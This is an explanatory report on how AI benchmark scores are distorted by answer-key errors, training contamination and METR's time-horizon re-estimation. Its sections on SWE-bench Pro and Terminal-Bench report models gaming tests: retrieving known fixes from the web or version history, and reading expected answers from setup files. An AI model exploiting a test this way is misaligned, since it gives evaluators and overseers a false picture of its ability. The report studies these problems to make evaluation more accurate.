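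Reviewers can check for one-sidedness by examining a random sample of items, including ones that every strong model passes, without seeing any model's answers. Epoch AI's early second reviews used a random sample and found errors in 5% of problems, but the later audit found them in 42%, so random sampling isn't enough if the reviewers can't spot the errors.

### Models that help to correct their own test

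AI models can now spot benchmark errors that expert reviewers missed, but some of these models are also scored on the same benchmarks. According to abvx, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of the FrontierMath errors. OpenAI also has a stake in the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems, owns them, and can see all the solutions except those to a set of about 50.

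A model used to find errors in an answer key could bias the corrections even if its developer has no bad intent. It is most likely to detect errors in problems it can solve, so those problems will tend to be the ones corrected. Errors in problems that it can't solve, but that a rival might, are more likely to stay in the key and keep the rival's score too low.

The main defense is human review. A mathematician who is told that the fourth line of a solution has a wrong sign can check that line without trusting the model that found the mistake, and checking is far easier than finding it unaided. The check is necessary because models also get corrections wrong. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, and the checker proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. Accepting such fixes automatically would put new errors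 into a benchmark's answer key.

Human review removes false alarms, but it can't make the corrections balanced if the reviewers see only the problems that one model flagged. Using models from several companies to search for errors would help, since each would notice some that the others missed.

The FrontierMath scores give mixed evidence of bias. The two GPT models each solved 12 or 13 more Tier 4 problems on version 2 than on version 1, while Google's co-mathematician solved eight more. One would expect this gap if GPT-5.5 had chosen which errors to fix, but the co-mathematician's unlimited computation on version 1 could also explain it. However, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the first leader on version 2, ten points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro on Tier 4 and level with it on Tiers 1–3, so any advantage to OpenAI's models was too small to put them first.

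### Other tests with human errors

In physics, too, a model's answers have exposed mistakes in the reference solutions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, and it got the right final answer on 49. Graders had first marked several of those answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. If the reference solution for the one remaining failure is also wrong, correcting it could raise the score by at most two percentage points.

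The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many disciplines, took a different approach. They issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, called HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it in October 2026. The choice of questions can change the average difficulty as well as the error rate, so HLE-Diamond is partly a different test, and its scores are not simply corrected scores on the original exam. Comparing a model's results on the questions that both versions share would help separate the two effects.

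Epoch AI has also built a test that needs no reference answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

Errors can still enter when someone translates a conjecture into Lean. An existing Google project supplied 50 of the 68 translations, and Epoch AI had an AI model write the other 18. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* warns that some may contain mistakes. Such mistakes would probably raise scores, because a slip in stating a famous open problem can easily make it trivially true or trivially false, and a model gets credit for settling it either way. Reviewers also have good reason to examine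 the successes, since each one should be a new mathematical result. An audit of this test is therefore likely to focus on the successes and revise scores down.

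## When models have seen the test

Most corrections to FrontierMath's answer key raised scores. Contamination, a model's exposure to test questions or answers before the test, usually makes scores too high, and evaluators can't undo it by correcting the answer key. Proof of exposure doesn't show how much to lower a score, because a model that has read the solution to a problem might have solved it anyway.

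### Degrees of exposure

The most direct form of contamination is a copy of the test questions and answers in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes the usual ways test material gets in. Web crawlers collect the benchmark's own files, along with blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its questions with worked solutions. Similar questions also enter through fine-tuning data, and some developers add test items on purpose to raise their ranking. Paraphrases and translations also count as contamination because they keep a problem's structure while changing its words.

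Training on background material is a weaker form of contamination. Many coding benchmarks use past changes to open-source software, and the software's release notes describe those changes. Training on the notes may give a model a detail of the solution without exposing it to the test itself.

Models with web access can also find answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers leak onto the public web through papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, and then turn up in search results. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of contamination: finding a link to the benchmark's files, a page with the text or source of the question, or a page with both the question and its answer. In that study, Tongyi Deep Research, an AI agent that searches the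 web, found answers online for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, and got about 97% of those questions right.

Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without using its items, for example by training on similar tasks in the same answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and distinguishes it from leaked test items. Like contamination, benchmaxxing can produce gains that don't carry over to other work.

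### How much exposure adds to a score

Suppose a model has seen a share c of the items and succeeds on a share m of those. Without exposure, it would succeed on a share "clean" of all items. If the items it saw are as hard as the rest,

observed = (1 − c) × clean + c × m = clean + c(m − clean).

If a model with a clean score of 60% has seen 20% of the items and gets 95% of those right, it will score 60 + 0.2 × (95 − 60) = 67%. A weaker model with a clean score of 40%, the same exposure and the same accuracy on the items it has seen will score 51%. Contamination raises the weaker model's score by 11 points, compared with 7 for the stronger one, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 16.

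Anyone who knows c and m can work backwards:

clean = (observed − c × m) / (1 − c).

Outsiders rarely know what share of the test items a model saw or how it scored on them. If they know only that the model scored 67% and saw at most 30% of the items, its score without that exposure could be anywhere from 67%, if exposure made no difference, down to 53%, if it saw 30% of the items and got all of them right.

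Even when evaluators can tell which items a model saw, those items may differ in difficulty from the rest. Wang and colleagues estimate that finding benchmark material online raised scores by up to 4%, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches had turned up no links to benchmark material. With so few questions, the difference could easily be luck. On MedMCQA, the agent instead scored lower on all questions (87.3%) than on those without such links (90.2%), probably because it searched longer on hard questions and so found more benchmark material for them.

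### Experiments with known exposure

Researchers can avoid these problems by contaminating models on purpose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test with 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies barely changed the scores, but at around 100 copies they jumped close to the maximum. When the team reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero.

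In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) found that gains from seeing test answers survived rewording. Singh wrote 2,048 short database and Python tasks, each with four possible values to choose from. A private list determined the right one, so no model could work it out from the task. Singh then trained two versions each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and showed each version the answers to a different half of the tasks. Every task therefore had a result from a version that had seen the answer and from one that hadn't. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points on reworded tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points after changes to the names and layout of the data.

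The two experiments probably differ because the models learned different things. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had at most 344 million parameters, far too few to solve the problems, and could only reproduce whole solutions. Singh's models needed one small fact, which is useful however the question is worded. A test with reworded questions will detect memorized solutions but can miss a memorized fact like this.

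Singh's results also show that m can be low. Each answer record appeared 32 times in training, yet the models chose the right value only 28% to 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Detection methods and what they miss

Developers can search their training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. This search misses paraphrases, and outsiders usually can't run it because they don't have the data. Benchmark creators can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files. Developers can then filter out any document that contains it, and a model that reproduces the string was almost certainly trained on such a document. A blog post that paraphrases a test question and omits the canary string will pass both checks.

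Another approach is to compare models trained before a benchmark's release with models trained after it. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this with 12 models and 11 benchmarks, but for nine benchmarks, none of the models had been trained before the release. In a larger set of 69 models, the few that had were old and weak, so the effect of exposure to the test could not be separated from differences in ability. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the estimated effect of exposure was positive or negative depending on how they weighted the questions.

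Xiao and Cheng then compared each model's accuracy on original questions and on paraphrases of them. They checked the method on 74 models that other researchers had trained under known conditions, most of them on leaked test items. Training on the test gave models an average advantage of 18.7 points on the original wording, while two control models trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no advantage. But paraphrasing made one benchmark, HellaSwag, about 21 points harder even for clean models, so evaluators need a clean model for comparison. The method also missed every model that had trained on the paraphrases themselves, although newly written questions identified those models.

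Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a null result from a similar test. CharXiv Reasoning asks questions about charts in scientific papers, and Anthropic found most of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs in the training data. Staff rewrote 100 items so that the answers changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. Models relying on remembered answers should have scored lower.

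This is good evidence that a large leak of test items added little to the scores. It can't rule out a small effect, because a score near 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of about three points, and the rewritten items may have been slightly easier. Anthropic also found many images from another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, in its training data. It couldn't write equivalent versions of most of those questions, so it left the benchmark out of the system card.

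Evaluators can also write a completely new test to the same design, as Scale AI did in 2024 when it modeled GSM1k on GSM8K. They then have to show that the new test is equally hard, and the test stays uncontaminated only until its questions spread.

A recall probe checks whether a model can reproduce test material that isn't in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a probe of four base models (models not yet trained as assistants). The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, and even copied a typo. Over all its runs, it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, an old programming test, along with their reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

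A model that reproduces long passages exactly has almost certainly been exposed to them, but failure to reproduce them is only weak evidence that it hasn't. As Singh's experiment shows, a model can make some use of a fact it can't reliably recall, and later training can hide signs of exposure.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had both contaminated tasks and faulty grading. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its tasks from problems that developers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix, which must pass a set of hidden tests. Many of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. In August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that looked sound. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*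 (2024), autonomous software engineering was a key part of one of the risk levels in the company's safety policy.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. On February 23, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

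The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the description, and the other 5.1% had various other problems. One task was to add support for Python's type hints to a diagram tool. Its tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never gives that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

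If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The apparent slowdown around 80% would then be partly due to a limit of the test, as on the first version of FrontierMath.

But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these tasks, which the company had judged almost impossible, and this added 6.2 percentage points to its score. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, a detail found in the release notes. Knowing Django's history is useful to a working programmer, but these notes describe the change the model was supposed to make, and a programmer working on new software has no such notes.

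OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for recall of the tasks. GPT-5 questioned each model about every task, varying its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much specific detail each one recalled, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced parts of the original fixes or task descriptions for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks affected, so its results don't provide a value for c.

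### Scores above 83.6%

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over five runs. That is about 469 of the 500 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 sound tasks, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones.

Three explanations are plausible. The model may have remembered details of the original fixes, or it may have read the surrounding code well enough to guess what the tests required. OpenAI's reviewers may also have judged some tasks too harshly, since their category included "extremely difficult" tasks as well as impossible ones.

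Anthropic tested the first explanation by having a Claude model compare every solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the tested model had memorized the fix. Anthropic then removed the suspicious tasks and scored the models again. At its main setting, which removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions, Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points before any tasks were removed, so Anthropic concluded that memorization didn't explain the improvement. It also acknowledged that the new model had probably memorized some of the harder suspicious tasks.

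The filter looks for copied code and comments, so it could easily miss a model that remembered only the name of a required function and wrote the rest itself. Many of the faulty tasks would require no more memorization than that. Anthropic's comparison is therefore better evidence of a real improvement over Claude Opus 4.6 than of the 93.9% score.

Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so a reported score could be too low or too high. Suppose a model scores 80%, passing 400 of 500 tasks. If it passed none of the 82 faulty tasks, it solved 400 of the 418 sound ones, or 96%. If it passed all 82 faulty tasks from memory, it solved only 318 of the sound ones, or 76%. If it had also memorized solutions to some sound tasks, its unaided success rate would be lower still.

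### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks, as a replacement. It had probed models for recall of the test and found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

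Some of these faults make tasks too easy, because the tests check too little. The agents judged this to be the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. The remaining faults mostly cause correct solutions to fail, and affect about 23% to 25% of tasks. If those tasks were all impossible, no model could score above about 77%, and the best score was above this ceiling too.

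Other audits found many faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about an audit of the whole set, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that the data company Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, so it has an interest in the result.

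Models also looked up answers during the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. An AI auditor read all 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting and found that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes. The fix usually came from the public web, and sometimes from the project's own version history, which the test setup had left in place. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

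The model had retrieved fixes for about 400 tasks but solved only about 100 fewer when it had to work alone, so it could probably have solved about three quarters of the copied tasks anyway. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding by Scale AI for another model. That model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks, and it still passed 237 of them (68%) with GitHub blocked.

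*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, released in October 2026, describes a repaired version of the test. Scale AI repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the original set. But 223 of the repairs changed only the grading files, often just to run fewer irrelevant tests, so it doesn't follow that two thirds of the tasks were broken. When a task's instructions were rewritten, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. The new setup also blocks internet access and grades each solution in a fresh copy of the software environment.

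Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, and every task was solvable by at least one model. But the repairs mostly dealt with faults that made correct solutions fail, and *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the new version accept a wrong solution. Dan and colleagues also note that blocking internet access doesn't stop models from using fixes they memorized in training.

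### Why contamination is harder to correct

After correcting an answer key, evaluators can rescore every model in the same way. But contamination varies between models, and evaluators can't remove what a model learned in training.

Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test covering nine programming languages, show that exposure can be uneven even when it happens during the test. The table compares scores from the original setup with scores after version history and most internet access were removed.

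| Model and effort setting | Original setup (%) | Restricted setup (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2 | 82.0 | −9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | −7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.0 | 75.2 | −3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.8 | 74.4 | −3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3 | 76.1 | −0.3 |

Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, falls from second place to last, and Claude Opus 4.6 rises from last to second. The apparent gain from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 also shrinks, from 14.8 points in the original setup to 6.0 in the restricted one. Some of the difference may come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, although the restricted setup still let models download software packages.

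Xiao and Cheng argue that model rankings remain reliable despite contamination. They ranked 47 public models on original and paraphrased versions of four benchmarks. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. If every model has seen the same popular test, all the scores rise together and the order stays the same. In their simulation, the ranking changed little until half the models had an extra advantage of about 16 points on half the items, whereas 95% of the differences they measured were below 3.5 points.

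This is strong evidence for those models and tests, but the models included families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, which are now old, and the tests did not let models look anything up. Exposure can be much lower, even among newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average of the four models it compared over 20 benchmarks, 85.2%. When the researchers marked as wrong every item that a model had reproduced in the recall probe, ERNIE's average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points.

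The reversal doesn't prove that ERNIE is the weakest model, because marking all leaked items wrong assumes that it could have solved none of them. On GSM8K, the adjustment cuts its score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But ERNIE had reproduced 80.1% of the questions, so its adjusted score could not exceed 19.9%. It answered about 86% of the remaining questions correctly. If those questions were clean and as hard as the leaked ones, contamination added only about five points. They may not be clean, since the probe counts only exact reproductions. These figures establish only that the clean score lies between 17.2% and 91.2%, assuming that exposure did not lower the score.

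Cheating during a test is easier to correct because evaluators can read the records of what the model did. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, gives an example from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Another AI model reviewed all 500 successful attempts and found that the tested model had exploited the test environment in 24 of them, for example by reading the expected answer in a setup file. Counting those as failures lowered the score from 70.2% to 66.9%. The reviewing model can make mistakes, but anyone with the records can check its decisions.

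Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard publish the results of its audits and leakage checks, along with a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The second score is useful even if nobody knows what a model would score without contamination, because a large gap between the two scores is a reason not to rely on a small lead.

Developers have also moved to newer tests. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) looked at the reports for three leading models in October 2026 and found that they used benchmarks such as DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, which limits contamination. Agents also work on the tasks without internet access.

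New tasks don't prevent developers from tuning models to a benchmark's style. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) found that models tuned for SWE-bench did much better on it than the models they were built from, but generally no better on other coding tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results on MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 DeepSWE tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of the fall may be because the changed tasks are harder, as with the paraphrases of HellaSwag. To find out how much, evaluators would need to run a model they know has not been tuned to DeepSWE.

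## When the measuring scale is re-estimated: METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reports a model's ability as a length of time instead of a percentage of correct answers. It has re-estimated this scale several times since 2025. Some revisions came from new tasks, but one changed a leading model's result by more than two hours without any new runs.

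METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. It describes how difficult the task is, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than a person would.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

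METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average and are paid to complete tasks as quickly as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives a single very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If a task has no usable timing, an expert estimates one. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, this applied to 29% of the 228 tasks METR used for most of 2026.

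Each model then attempts each task usually six or eight times, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Staff also look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting the scoring program, and re-mark them.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each model. The probability of success on a task with human time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h and β are chosen to fit that model's results. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how quickly success falls away on longer tasks. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

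horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes when β is 1 and about 12 minutes when β is 0.6.

A model can consistently succeed on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

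Repeating a run on the same task adds little information. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 24,008 runs on the 228 tasks in METR's public data, but Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time. They would have expected about 60% if the runs had been independent. The number of different tasks limits the accuracy of a time horizon much more than the number of runs does.

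### From TH1 to TH1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite, TH1, with a larger one called TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others, so the total rose from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its runs from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute.

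METR's main comparison gives the old and new estimates for seven models. The last column below is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new estimate to the old one, so a doubling and a halving count as changes of equal size.

| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change | Log revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | +0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +0.44 |
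| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | +0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% | +0.07 |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | −0.86 |
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | −0.43 |

The mean log revision is about −0.04, so the increases and decreases almost cancel. But their typical size, measured by the root mean square, is about 0.42, which means a typical revision multiplied or divided a horizon by about 1.5 (e^0.42 ≈ 1.5).

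The revisions raised all five horizons above 50 minutes and lowered both horizons below 10 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of GPT-4 (1106) on TH1 and 59 times as long on TH1.1.

The re-estimate steepened the trend. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which means horizons grew about 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. The estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

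### A better measurement or a different test

A regression of the seven log revisions on the logs of the first estimates gives a slope of +0.26. The slope should be negative if the revisions are noise and zero if they are news, so at first sight they look like neither.

That slope depends on two versions of GPT-4 and drops to 0.03 without them. The other five models are newer, and their time horizons all rose, by 23% on average. GPT-4o's time horizon, which METR reports separately, also fell, from 9.2 minutes to 5, so the decline among weaker models is probably not specific to one model. But seven models is a very small sample, and the results aren't independent because every model faced the same change of tasks. The sample isn't random either, since METR left out many models that were far from the frontier when they came out.

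METR considers the change partly a redefinition, because it thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so that TH1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. The change also improved the measurement. METR repaired or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat, and the additional long tasks made the top of the scale more precise. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. The closest economic parallel is the American switch to chain weighting in 1996, which also combined a new definition with a better method.

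METR tested a few models with every combination of old and new tasks and software. For o3, the new tasks raised the horizon from 94 minutes to 116 in Vivaria, the old software, and from 78 to 119 in Inspect, the new software. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old tasks and old software, about 6 minutes with either one replaced, and 5 minutes with both replaced. This result is harder to interpret because whichever change is made first accounts for most of the fall. Chance also affects each result, because METR had to run the model again. METR concluded that, across models, the software had a relatively small effect.

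METR also noted that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. This is true of six of the seven models in the table, but the new estimate for GPT-4 (1106), 3.6 minutes, is below its old lower limit of 4.0 minutes. Staying within the intervals was an easy test because they allow for the variation from drawing an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, 102 of them unchanged.

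### Joining the old series to the new one

METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. Of the rest, some were no longer available, and others had been too weak at release to affect the trend. Retesting GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. To draw a trend from 2019, METR combined the TH1 values for these three models with TH1.1 values for later ones.

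The joined series has a doubling time of 196.5 days, almost the same as the 195.8 days on TH1. The similarity is weak evidence that the long trend is robust, because the earliest points could not change. GPT-4's horizon fell, so growth before GPT-4 now looks slower and growth after it looks faster, and the two changes roughly cancel. METR found that a straight line fitted the joined series slightly less well.

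Economists face the same problem when a statistical office changes the base of a series. They often find a period with both old and new figures, then multiply the whole old series by the ratio of new to old. This removes the jump at the join and keeps the old growth rates. It works best when the ratio is about the same wherever the two series overlap.

METR's old and new series have no such stable ratio. The new horizon is 0.42 times the old one for GPT-4 (1106), 0.65 times for GPT-4 (0314) and 1.55 times for GPT-5. Scaling the horizons of the three earlier models by the ratio for GPT-4 (0314), which is the closest of these to the point where the two series are joined, would add about 0.6 doublings to a total of 12 or 13 and shorten the long-run doubling time by roughly 5%. But nobody knows whether GPT-2's horizon would have fallen as much as GPT-4's did.

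The US Bureau of Economic Analysis could apply chain weights to earlier decades because it had records of old prices and quantities. METR lacks comparable records for old models that never attempted the new tasks. It tested an early GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew those models, but only with the old software.

The two versions can also get mixed up within a single page. In August 2026, the FAQ on METR's page of current results still listed GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is the TH1 figure. The TH1.1 estimate is 3 hours 34 minutes.

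### The same runs, a different curve

In February 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. On March 3 it lowered the figure to 11 hours 59 minutes after finding a mistake in its statistics.

METR explains that the program that fitted the curves penalized large values of β. Statisticians often use this technique, called regularization, to stop a curve from following chance variation too closely, but here it made every curve too flat. A very capable model passes most of the tasks, so its success rate falls to 50% only near the longest tasks in the data, and a flatter curve puts that point at a longer task length. For example, if a model's 80% horizon is 70 minutes, roughly the figure for Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon is 11.8 hours when β is 0.6 and 18.7 hours when β is 0.5.

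For weak models, most of the data lie beyond the 50% point, so a flatter curve tends to lower the horizon. The mistake had therefore slightly exaggerated progress. Correcting it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models' horizons less.

The same sensitivity can make a better performance look worse. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had to be shallow to fit a few failures on very easy tasks, and a shallow curve also predicts more success on very long ones. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper.

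METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data, and the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. The version that best predicted results on tasks it had not been fitted to used the same slope for every model. The table compares its estimate with some of METR's others.

| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| First release, February 2026 | about 14 h 30 min |
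| After the March 3 correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

All of these fall within the 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours given in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, though the last only just does. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and more of the human completion times for those tasks are guesses.

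### Errors in the human times

METR fits the curve as if each task's human time were exact. It estimates that 80% of times from a single attempt fall within a factor of about three of the true value, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too high, just as record benchmark scores tend to be partly due to good luck. A model that completes tasks with overestimated times gets credit for longer tasks than it completed.

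To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to data with no error. This cut the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but made no substantial difference to models before Opus 4.5. The method is very uncertain. When METR added about as much error as the data already contained, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. METR couldn't rule out a true reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

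METR also ran a simpler check, counting every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent models' horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. The high estimates therefore don't depend on a few tasks with greatly exaggerated times.

Other errors may make the horizons too low. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who spent a long time on a task and failed. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*.

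### The private tasks

About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public. When METR left these out, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks for contamination found no sign that the model had memorized the relevant ones. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five public machine learning research tasks. On the four where Opus 4.5 had room to improve, its average success rate was 25%, while Opus 4.6 averaged about 97%. METR noted that these tasks involve optimizing something, which Opus 4.6 is generally very good at. METR suspected that the fall mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

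The comparison can't settle the question of contamination, because leaving out the public tasks also removes all of RE-Bench. If Opus 4.6 did equally well on new, unpublished optimization tasks, that would be strong evidence against it.

### Beyond the longest tasks

By spring 2026, the best models had nearly saturated the suite. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." TH1.1 had no tasks longer than 30 hours. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, over twice as many as TH1, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, compared with six in TH1.

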